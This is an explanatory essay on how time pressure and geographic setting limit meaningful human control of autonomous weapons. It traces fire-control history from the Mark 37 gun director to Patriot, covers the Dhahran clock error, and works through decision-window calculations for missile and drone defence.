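# Time pressure and geographic setting as limits on meaningful human control of weapons

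## What it means for a person to control a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets by itself once a person has activated it. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and some newer ones search an area for hours before they strike. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough knowledge, time and means of action to decide on the use of force themselves. Governments, armed forces and campaigners disagree about exactly what it requires. Under almost any definition, though, two practical things limit it: how long a person has to judge the situation and step in, and where the weapon operates. Controlling a weapon over an empty stretch of sea is a very different task from controlling one in a crowded city.

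The word "autonomous" describes what a weapon does and has little to do with how it looks or how advanced its software is. Many military drones are not autonomous, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, since a remote operator may make all the targeting decisions, and some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence. An autonomous weapon does need a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings (a shape, a heat pattern, a radar signal, a speed) that it treats as a target. The user can know the profile without knowing which object will match it, or when and where.

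### Types of weapon, and the loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US military. The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who picks the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile is a common example. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself to the target with its own sensor, the seeker. Some missiles lock on only after launch. The Department still counts these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the chosen target is the only one within the seeker's reach when it switches on. The label therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. If a crew fires it too early, towards airspace that a second aircraft is about to enter, the seeker may lock on to a target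 nobody chose. A group of targets must also be specific, such as a particular formation of tanks, so a weapon sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous.

A supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop an engagement. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020), a survey of the legal and ethical debate, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, the gun detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an order, and the crew's job is to stop the firing if something is wrong. The US definitions class the Phalanx as autonomous rather than partly autonomous because it needs no further input once it is on.

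The third example is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy NG attacks radars. Its users assign it an area, where it can patrol for several hours until it detects a signal that fits its target profile. They have chosen the class of target and the area, but nobody has chosen the individual radar.

Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the directive defines an autonomous weapon almost exactly as its 2012 predecessor did, except that it drops the word "human" before "operator". However, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update, arguing that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

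People also describe the same differences by speaking of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A person is "in the loop" when nothing fires until that person acts, "on the loop" when the weapon fires unless that person stops it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can approve or stop a strike once the weapon is active. The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew a finer scale, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt slightly:

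1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can override or abort.
5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people fixed at the planning or activation stage, and no human takes any further part.

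A person is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4 and out of the loop at level 5. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine as revised in April 2026 describes present practice as "human in the loop" and looks ahead to systems in which AI starts the action and people monitor it. That would be a move from level 3 or below to level 4. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

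The loop terms are limited because they describe a person's position but not what the person knows or how long he or she has to decide. An operator at level 3 who approves every suggestion within a second is in the loop, but it is hard to say what that operator has decided.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after a treaty article on the legal review of new weapons. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute, traces the phrase to a report the group published in 2013.

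The group started from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not have control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it must be substantive. The word "meaningful" refers to this minimum level of control without specifying what it is.

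According to Trabucco, the 2013 report listed three elements: adequate information about the target and the likely effects, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. In April 2016 Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, presented a fuller list of four elements at a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

Control first requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon should respond as its users expect, seldom fail, avoid causing the harm they want to prevent when it does fail, and be understandable to the people who operate it. Control also requires accurate information about the result the commander wants, the weapon, and the surroundings. For example, a commander using a weapon that targets tanks needs to know what else might match the target profile, how far the blast reaches, and whether civilians are nearby.

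Timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention, is the element of meaningful human control that time pressure affects most directly. A person has to activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still accurate, and if the weapon will run for long, someone may need to be able to stop it. In their 2016 briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes accept that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake, and that another system or process may do the intervening. This is a large concession, because no person can act in picoseconds. At that end of the range, human control can only mean a safeguard that people built in beforehand.

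The last element is accountability, for the commander and also for the organisations that make the weapon and supply the information.

### The legal duties that control is meant to serve

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the three IHL duties that matter most here.

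- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the military ones. An attack that nobody has directed at a specific military objective is indiscriminate, and so unlawful.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive next to the concrete and direct military advantage.
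- **Precautions in attack.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three require a judgement about particular circumstances at a particular time. A building that is a military objective in the morning may no longer be one by the afternoon. Article 36 adds that only people can owe these duties. A weapon programmed to fire at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is running a process, not applying the law. A commander has to foresee the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful.

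Article 36 concludes from this that people must make a legal judgement about each attack, and that a machine may not go on from one attack to the next without a new judgement. But nobody has settled how large "an attack" can be, and it may involve several shots at several objects. The group gives the example of several fighting vehicles. If they stand together in a bounded area that the commander knows, it seems reasonable to treat a strike on all of them as one attack. If the same vehicles are spread over a wider and wider area, about which the commander knows less and less, the single judgement made at the start eventually covers too much to be meaningful. The group fears that autonomous weapons will stretch the concept of an attack until one approval covers what used to require many.

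Trabucco disagrees about what existing law implies. She argues that IHL does not explicitly require human control, and that although every weapon must comply with the rules, one that passes a legal review does so. She is right about the text of the treaty, and Article 36 itself grants that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow limit. But a commander cannot learn from a general review of a weapon whether a school bus is in the search area at the time of a particular attack, and the duty to take precautions falls on whoever plans or decides on that attack.

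### Why states still dispute the phrase

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. One complaint in those talks is that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states define the control they want. Article 36 is right, but its reply also concedes that the phrase "meaningful human control" does not by itself define the control required.

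In the phrase "meaningful human control", the choice of noun matters more than the adjective. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then be unable to recall the weapon, whereas "control" at least suggests that somebody could. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, keeps the original phrase and holds that accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control. The December 2025 draft by the experts who negotiate for states under the convention, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), uses both nouns in "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegates spent part of a session in September 2025 arguing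 over what those words mean. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Türkiye states that references to control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not demand constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Trabucco objects to the elements themselves. IHL already obliges attackers to gather information, so in her view that element adds nothing. She also argues that requiring a person to start each attack sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes after an attack, too late to affect what the weapon does. The last objection seems the weakest, since people who expect to answer for a result tend to take more care beforehand, as Roff and Moyes argue. She is right that control reduces speed, but this does not show that a weapon is under control without the positive action.

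The dispute remains open. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without agreeing that it should be legally binding.

### Two measures of time, two features of place

Whichever phrase states agree on, someone will have to apply it to actual weapons. The terms "timely" and "context" are too vague for that because each covers two separate quantities.

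The *decision window* is the time between when an operator has usable information and the last moment a decision can change the outcome. Trabucco opens her essay with an invented example. A drone alerts its operators that a vehicle carrying enemy fighters will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer, and six noncombatants die. The operator's decision window was under fifteen seconds because the vehicle was so close to the residential area.

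The *unsupervised interval* is the time between the last moment a human can stop or redirect a weapon and the last moment it can strike. For a missile that nobody can call off, it is the whole flight. During this interval, the operator's alertness and training make no difference, and the commander's information gets older. People and vehicles enter or leave the area, and the commander may no longer want the attack.

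Place also has two aspects. One is the size of the area of operation, where the weapon may search and strike. The other is what that area contains, including civilians, friendly forces, passing traffic and objects that resemble the target. Article 36 reasons that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operating time reduces predictability and therefore control. This condition matters because a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a much smaller area of land. Trabucco likewise distinguishes most of the sea, and uninhabited desert and forest, from cities. A limit on area alone would therefore leave much of the risk unaddressed.

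A weapon can do well on one of these quantities and badly on another. The crew of the ship's close-in gun can order it to cease fire at any moment. Only the rounds already in the air are beyond recall, for a second or two, so the unsupervised interval is almost zero. The decision window, however, is short. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds. If the crew first has a usable track at five kilometres, they have about fifteen seconds before impact, and less than that to decide, because the gun needs part of that time to engage the missile.

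Planners may have hours to study the area before they launch a Harpy NG. But if they have no link to call the munition off, it can go unsupervised for the whole patrol. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that civilians may enter the area in that time, and that the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold.

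## From electro-mechanical fire control to networked software

To attack a moving target, a person or machine must detect it, compute where to aim, decide to attack, and fire. A person may also be able to stop the attack. On 1940s warships, people did most of this, but machines computed where to aim. Machines have since taken over one step after another, and on some weapons the crew's only remaining job is to stop the firing.

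### Machines that aimed guns, and people who fired them

A ship's gunner shooting at an aircraft has to aim at the point where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. The correct aim depends on the target's distance, speed and course, the shell's flight time, and the roll of the ship. Early in the twentieth century, navies began to use rangekeepers, mechanical computers whose gears and motors continuously estimated an enemy ship's range and calculated where to aim the heavy guns.

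The US Navy's Mark 37 system did this against aircraft from the Second World War into the early Cold War. *Linear-Rate Antiaircraft Fire Control Systems*, a chapter of the Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, describes its main parts. The director, a rotating housing high in the ship, held six or seven men with telescopes, a rangefinder and a radar. The computer was below decks in a plotting room, next to a gyroscope that measured the deck's tilt.

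The operating manual, the Bureau of Ordnance's *Gun Fire Control System Mark 37* (1949), sets out what each man did when an aircraft came into view. The control officer swung the director towards it and reported "on target" to the plotting room. An assistant checked the identification signal and told him whether the aircraft was friendly. The pointer then turned a handwheel to keep his telescope's horizontal cross hair on the aircraft, the trainer did the same with the vertical one, and the radar operator followed the range. The computer used their readings to work out the gun angles and the fuze setting, and motors moved the guns. But the guns did not fire until the control officer ordered "commence firing" and the pointer closed his firing key. The control officer could stop the firing with his own switch.

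The crew also had to help the computer estimate the target's speed. Whenever a cross hair was on the aircraft, the pointer or trainer pressed a key, and the computer corrected its estimate. The manual gives the speed of this correction as a time constant, the time in which an error shrinks to about 37 percent of its starting value. If the aircraft flew at 300 knots and the computer started from 200, the estimate rose to 263 knots after one time constant, 286 after two and 295 after three. With a time constant of two seconds, reaching 295 knots took six seconds of steady tracking. On computers the Navy had not yet modified, the constant for bearing and elevation reached 14 seconds at 20,000 yards, and the Bureau of Ordnance admitted that crews then had difficulty getting a solution.

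The computer also sent its prediction of the target's movement back to the director, where motors turned the telescopes and radar to match, so the men only had to correct the remaining error.

In the summer of 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at Britain. They were smaller than aircraft and flew low, at about 380 miles an hour. The defenders used a new combination of equipment against them. Once operators had picked a target, the American SCR-584 radar followed it automatically, replacing the pointer and trainer. An electronic director computed the aim, and motors turned the 90 mm guns. A proximity fuze, a small radio device inside each shell, detonated it near the target, so nobody had to predict when it should explode.

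Discover's *This Tycoon's Secret Radar Lab Helped Win WWII* reports that the automated guns shot down 1,286 flying bombs between 17 July and 31 August, 34 percent of those launched at Britain in that period. The guns had also moved to the coast, so the equipment may not have been the only reason for this success. The head of Britain's anti-aircraft command called the arrangement "a robot defense", but soldiers still chose the targets, loaded the guns and opened fire.

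### Homing torpedoes and SAGE

Another kind of weapon automated the end of the attack. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, begins the American history of such weapons with the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that aircraft first dropped in combat in May 1943. The aircrew decided to attack and released the torpedo, which used underwater microphones around its middle to locate a German submarine by its noise, then steered itself towards the submarine and struck it. Nobody could call the torpedo back after its release.

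*Taming Killer Robots* (Cook 2019), a paper by a US Air Force lawyer, classes homing torpedoes as "human in the loop" because a person selects the target. This fits the usual definition, but the person was in the loop only until release. After that, the torpedo could not be controlled any more than a modern missile without a data link can.

According to Work, the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then the prospect of atomic bombers over American cities pushed the US military towards automating air defence. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) controlled the air defence of the continental United States from the late 1950s. Its computers combined data from radars around the edge of the country into tracks (estimates of each aircraft's position and movement) and showed operators which defences were within range. The operators then ordered an interception. Later, SAGE could send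 updated target data to the defences with no person in between. In 1956, the Navy began work on a smaller version for its task forces.

SAGE operators still decided whether to attack, but with less evidence than a Mark 37 crew had. The men in the director could recognise an aircraft's shape through a telescope. A SAGE operator saw a track that a computer had assembled from distant radars, and had to trust that it was accurate.

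### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

By the 1980s software could run the whole sequence, a capability developed because of the number and speed of incoming weapons. Work explains that the Army's Patriot system and the Navy's Aegis, which controls a ship's air and missile defence, have automatic modes for large raids that would overwhelm human operators. Crews of either system can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. The Phalanx gun also has an automatic mode.

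Other countries built similar weapons. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, list 28 air-defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. The Dutch Goalkeeper gun automatically performs every step from detection to destruction, including choosing the next target, and has a reported reaction time of five to six seconds. The French Crotale NG missile system reacts in about six seconds, and Watts and Bode describe its operator's role as a time-restricted veto. They relied partly on manufacturers' marketing material and warn that nobody outside the armed forces can be sure of the systems' exact capabilities.

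Patriot is the best-documented case because John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on it for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes the system's two modes. In both, the radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew add what they know from other sources. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. A single switch changes the mode from semi-automatic to automatic, which moves Patriot from level 3 to level 4 on Sharkey's scale.

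One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot would have been a minor concern compared with the attack itself. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, where the risk of misidentification is far greater. The Army included the automatic mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies, but when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the mode.

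That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Engaging a ballistic missile was too complex and too fast for an operator to authorise step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. In Hawley's account, the Army was so pleased with the results that it grew complacent, and in 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. He blames the design as well as the training, because the automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement. Official policy required "positive human control", but nobody defined it, and in his experience it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

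### What networked software changes

The Patriot battery of 1991 was already spread over several vehicles, with a radar, a control station, a communications group and eight launchers, and a separate centre coordinated up to six batteries. The US Army's newer Integrated Battle Command System connects radars and launchers from different weapon systems, so that a launcher can fire at a target that only a distant radar has detected. In Ukraine, large numbers of microphones pick up the sound of attack drones, and software sends the estimated flight paths to mobile gun crews. Those crews usually see the drone before they fire, but a missile crew whose only information comes through the network has no independent way to check it.

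These are examples of *cyber-physical weapon control*, in which networked software reads sensors, computes, and drives the launcher or gun in a closed loop. In a closed loop, the system keeps measuring the result and correcting itself. The software is new, but the Mark 37 already had part of this loop, since its computer and director exchanged signals continuously.

Software makes a weapon's behaviour much easier to change. The Navy had to modify the machine itself to alter a Mark 37 computer, and the manual gave separate instructions for modified and unmodified versions. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, shutting each system down for one to two hours to install a new version. Crews can also change what the weapon attacks through its settings, for instance by setting Patriot to intercept ballistic missiles but not aircraft. A crew that has trained on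 one version may therefore be operating a weapon that looks the same but behaves differently.

Some decisions have also moved to other people. When a Patriot crew selects automatic mode, the program already contains the rules for recognising a ballistic missile. The people who wrote those rules and those who entered that day's settings decided much of what the weapon would do. They may have done so years earlier and thousands of miles away, without knowing what would be in the sky.

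Faults are also harder to notice in software. When a target swerved sharply, the indicator dials on a Mark 37 computer spun, and the operator pressed a button to make the computer adapt faster. A wrong number in a program may show no outward sign until the weapon fails.

Finally, an enemy can attack the software. Cook counts hacking and simple coding errors among the new risks of autonomous weapons. His evidence comes from failed government computer projects and from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cut the Dow Jones index by nearly 10 percent in minutes. Investigators disagreed about whether one trader had manipulated other firms' algorithms. None of these cases involved a weapon, so they can't establish how often such attacks would succeed. Still, networked software accepts data from elsewhere by design, whereas a saboteur had to reach a Mark 37 computer to tamper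 with it. A data link supports human control by letting people call off a weapon after launch, but as Work points out, it also introduces new vulnerabilities.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. No Patriot missile was fired at it, and it killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* (May 1991). *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the software kept time.

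Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal, and the computer had room for only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. Arnold (2000), in *The Patriot Missile Failure*, works out the resulting error as about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours it had added up:

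100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 ticks × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A third of a second matters because of how the radar follows a missile. After detecting one, the system predicts where it will be next and processes only the radar returns from that region, the "range gate". An error in the time moves the gate away from the missile. GAO calculated the drift as follows:

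| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The target was outside the gate after about 20 hours of operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. GAO's distances are a little high for the Scud speed it gives elsewhere, about 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 metres a second). At that speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

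Rounding alone does not explain the miss, however. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel observes that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the computer started. If both pulse times contain nearly the same error, it disappears when the program subtracts one from the other. But programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate time conversion to only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software was now subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the whole accumulated error remained and the partial improvement made the tracking worse.

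The crew could have removed the error by turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but they did not know they needed to. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office had received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. According to GAO, officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

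So the crew's reactions in the last seconds made no difference, because the system could not track the Scud outside the gate and there was no engagement for an operator to approve or stop. Restarting the computer could have helped, and the crew could have done it at any time that day if someone had told them how many hours it could run before it needed a restart. That might still not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

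### A break with older weapons, or the next step?

Lawyers disagree about whether autonomous weapons belong in this series or break with it. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, accepted that gunpowder and nuclear bombs had also transformed war, but argued that autonomous weapons change who uses weapons, because the machine takes over targeting decisions. Cook agrees, remarking that nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and calls autonomous weapons "a fundamental departure from all the weapons to come before them".

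Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whose work Cook summarises, regard autonomous weapons as the latest generation of military technology. They say for now people make the important judgement when they decide where to send the weapon and how to program it. They accept that such weapons raise unique issues but think existing law is robust enough to deal with them.

The table compares the main systems, with the years in which they came into use.

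| System | Who or what detects the target | Who or what computes the aim | Who or what decides to attack | Who or what fires | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 37 guns, 1940s | Crew, with radar | Mechanical computer | Control officer | Pointer in the director | Control officer, until the shells leave |
| Fido torpedo, 1943 | Aircrew, then the torpedo | Torpedo | Aircrew | Aircrew | Nobody after release |
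| Radar-directed guns, 1944 | Crew, with a radar that follows the target | Electronic director | Crew | Crew | Crew, until the shells leave |
| SAGE, late 1950s | Radars and computers | Computers | Operators | Defences under the operators' orders | Operators, before the defences fire |
| Patriot, semi-automatic, 1984 | Radar and software | Software | Operator | Software, once authorised | Operator, even in flight |
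| Patriot, automatic, 1984 | Radar and software | Software | Software, unless an operator objects | Software | Operator, even in flight |

Schmitt and Thurnher are right that the change was gradual. Machines computed aim before 1943, and Fido could finish an attack on its own. Cook himself places autonomy at the far end of a continuum. He also writes that loitering munitions are the only weapons developed that work entirely without supervision, but this overlooks mines. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that listened for hostile submarines and released a homing torpedo at them. Work notes that CAPTOR needed no further human oversight once active.

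An important change in this otherwise gradual history lies between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. If the operator hesitates or is confused, the system does not fire in semi-automatic mode, but it does in automatic mode. Hawley, who had inside knowledge of the system, considered the semi-automatic mode a normal development from earlier air-defence systems and the automatic mode a discontinuity. Heyns and Cook therefore describe a real break, but it had already happened by the 1980s, in weapons that armed forces have used ever since.

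Neither answer settles whether new law is needed. Mines had long been familiar by 1980, but states still agreed that year on special restrictions for them in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

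## Where the time pressure comes from

Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in 1991 because Scuds arrived too fast for an operator to authorise each step. The missiles' speed and distance left the crews little choice. In other cases, commanders set the pace, and an analyst may have seconds to approve a strike that could wait until the next day. The analyst may feel as hurried as the Patriot operator, but a commander can relieve the analyst's pressure by allowing more time.

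### How much time one missile leaves

Suppose a missile flies straight at a ship at a constant speed *v*, and the ship's radar first detects it at a distance *Rd*. The crew want to destroy it no closer than a distance *Ri*, because debris from a nearer explosion could still hit the ship. Their interceptor flies at a speed *vm*, so it needs Ri/vm seconds to reach that point. In those seconds the missile covers another v × Ri/vm. The crew must therefore launch while the missile is still this far away:

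Ri + v × Ri/vm = Ri(1 + v/vm)

Dividing the distance from first detection to this point by the missile's speed gives the time before the crew must launch. The ship's own equipment uses up some of it. The radar needs several readings to form a track, the computer has to classify the object, and the launcher has to respond to the order. If these delays add up to *ts* seconds, the decision window is:

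**T = (Rd − Ri(1 + v/vm))/v − ts**

The curve of the Earth limits the range at which radar can detect a sea-skimming missile, so a more powerful radar at the same height would not detect it any sooner. The radar horizon in kilometres is approximately 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres, allowing for the slight bending of radar waves in the air. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km.

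The other inputs here are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship. Let the crew intercept at 5 km with an interceptor that flies at 900 metres a second, and let the system's own delay be 10 seconds. A missile at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, leaves:

(27,600 − 5,000 × 1.33)/300 − 10 ≈ 60 seconds

A missile at 900 metres a second leaves:

(27,600 − 5,000 × 2)/900 − 10 ≈ 10 seconds

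The second missile is three times as fast but leaves the crew only a sixth of the time to decide, partly because they have to launch when it is 10 km away instead of 6.7 km. The fixed 10-second delay also takes up about half of the time before launch, compared with a seventh for the slow missile. At roughly 1,460 metres a second, the crew have no time left to decide once the missile appears, so their only real decision is whether to have the system in automatic mode beforehand.

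Changing one input at a time shows what a navy could do about this.

| Change to the example | Window at 300 m/s | Window at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| System delay of 5 seconds instead of 10 | 65 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Interceptor that arrives instantly | 65 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Radar at 40 m instead of 20 m | 85 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Interception at 10 km instead of 5 km | 38 seconds | None |
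| Radar on an aircraft at 8,000 m | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |

Even a perfect interceptor would give the crew only about five more seconds. Raising the radar helps far more. The last row is an upper limit, though, because a real airborne radar would probably not pick out a small missile from nearly 380 km away. The distance to the horizon is fixed for a given radar height, but that height depends on what a navy buys and where it puts its aircraft.

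The example also understates the time pressure on the crew. It assumes that the radar detects the missile the moment it crosses the horizon, that the interceptor reaches full speed at once, and that one shot is enough. If the crew want to check whether the first shot hit before firing a second, and the check takes five seconds, the window against the slow missile shrinks to about 46 seconds. Against the fast missile, they would have to fire the first interceptor when the missile was 29 km away, before it had crossed the horizon. They therefore can't check the first shot before firing a second at the fast missile, and must either fire several interceptors at once or rely on one.

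### Several missiles at once

In a saturation attack, the attacker sends more weapons than the defender can handle one at a time. If four missiles arrive together and one operator must judge each in turn, the 60 seconds available for a slow missile become 15, and the 10 seconds for a fast one become 2.4. Twenty-five slow missiles arriving together would also leave 2.4 seconds each, so an attacker who cannot build a faster missile can create the same pressure by sending more slow ones.

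Dividing the window equally is a simplification. Missiles that arrive at intervals give the operator more time, and several operators can share the work if each has a separate part of the sky. But an operator who needs eight seconds to judge one track can still judge only seven of the slow missiles, or one of the fast ones, before the deadline.

The crew can also switch to automatic mode, which amounts to approving the defence against the whole raid at once instead of judging each missile individually. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to the British parliament, the Phalanx gun can reportedly track up to six targets at once. One approval may be enough if six missiles are inbound over a clear stretch of sea. It is much riskier if a seventh track is an airliner, because the operator has approved a category of objects and may not have looked at the airliner.

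### Comparing different defences

Armed forces publish few of the figures used in the formula. Manufacturers advertise reaction times, such as five to six seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, but these measure the equipment's delay, *ts*, rather than the time the operator has. The table therefore uses simple calculations from illustrative speeds and distances, and the last column lists what each figure measures.

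| Defence | Illustrative threat | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle protection system | Rocket-propelled grenade at 300 m/s, fired from 100 m | 0.3 seconds | Whole flight |
| Counter-rocket gun | Mortar bomb fired from 4 km | 29 seconds | Whole flight, without air resistance |
| Ship defence | Sea-skimming missile at 900 m/s | 10 seconds | Decision window |
| Ship defence | Sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s | 60 seconds | Decision window |
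| Ballistic missile defence | Scud at 1,676 m/s, detected at 80 km | 25 seconds | Decision window |
| Hypersonic missile defence | Glider at 2,000 m/s and 30 km altitude | 6 minutes | Radar horizon to impact |
| Drone defence | One drone at 50 m/s, detected at 10 km | 150 seconds | Decision window |
| Drone defence | Forty such drones together | 4 seconds each | Decision window, divided equally |

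A vehicle protection system is a set of small radars and launchers that destroys a rocket or missile just before it hits a tank. If the attacker fires from 30 metres, the system has 100 milliseconds to detect and destroy the projectile, which is too little time for a person to approve the interception. The crew decide when to switch the system on, and they need to consider any soldiers on foot nearby, because the countermeasure can injure them.

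The mortar bomb is in the air for longer, but the defenders cannot use all of that time. The radar must first detect the bomb and work out where it will land, and the gun can reach only the last part of the bomb's path. If detection takes 5 seconds and the gun can hit the bomb only in the last 8 seconds of its flight, at most 16 seconds remain for warning people, deciding and aiming.

Ballistic missiles also take much longer to arrive than the decision window suggests. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile with a range of 300 km flies for about four minutes. The table's 25 seconds assumes a Patriot-like battery with 10 seconds of system time and an interceptor that flies at 1,500 metres a second and hits the target 10 km away. A satellite or distant radar can warn the crew earlier, but they may still have to wait for their own radar before they can identify the target.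 When a Patriot crew shot down a friendly aircraft in one 2003 incident, the operator had less than ten seconds, according to an April 2026 paper by the US policy group ARI that draws on Hawley.

Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, often serve as the main example of a threat too fast for people to handle. Cowen and Williams (2021) write in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* that decision cycles approach zero when crews launch such weapons or defend against them. They give no figures, and the geometry does not support such a general claim. Hypersonic gliders fly high because dense air would heat and slow them, so a ship's radar has a line of sight to a glider at 30 km altitude from more than 700 km away. The radar may not be sensitive enough to detect the glider at that distance, and the crew may not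 know where it is heading until late. Even so, they could have more time than they would against a slower missile flying just above the waves.

### Drones in large numbers

The drone figures assume that a shell or missile travels at an average of 900 metres a second and reaches the drone at 2 km, with the same 10 seconds of system delay. An operator can easily deal with one drone in the time available, but a raid of forty leaves about as little time for each drone as a raid of four fast anti-ship missiles leaves for each missile.

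Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told a symposium in August 2025 that drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences. He wants a system that identifies each threat and chooses an interceptor or jammer by itself. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said, as Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reports. The Marine Corps had already begun training with MADIS, a defence system that carries radar, cameras, jammers, missiles and a 30 mm gun, and tracks threats much faster than a person can. In March 2025, the company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous.

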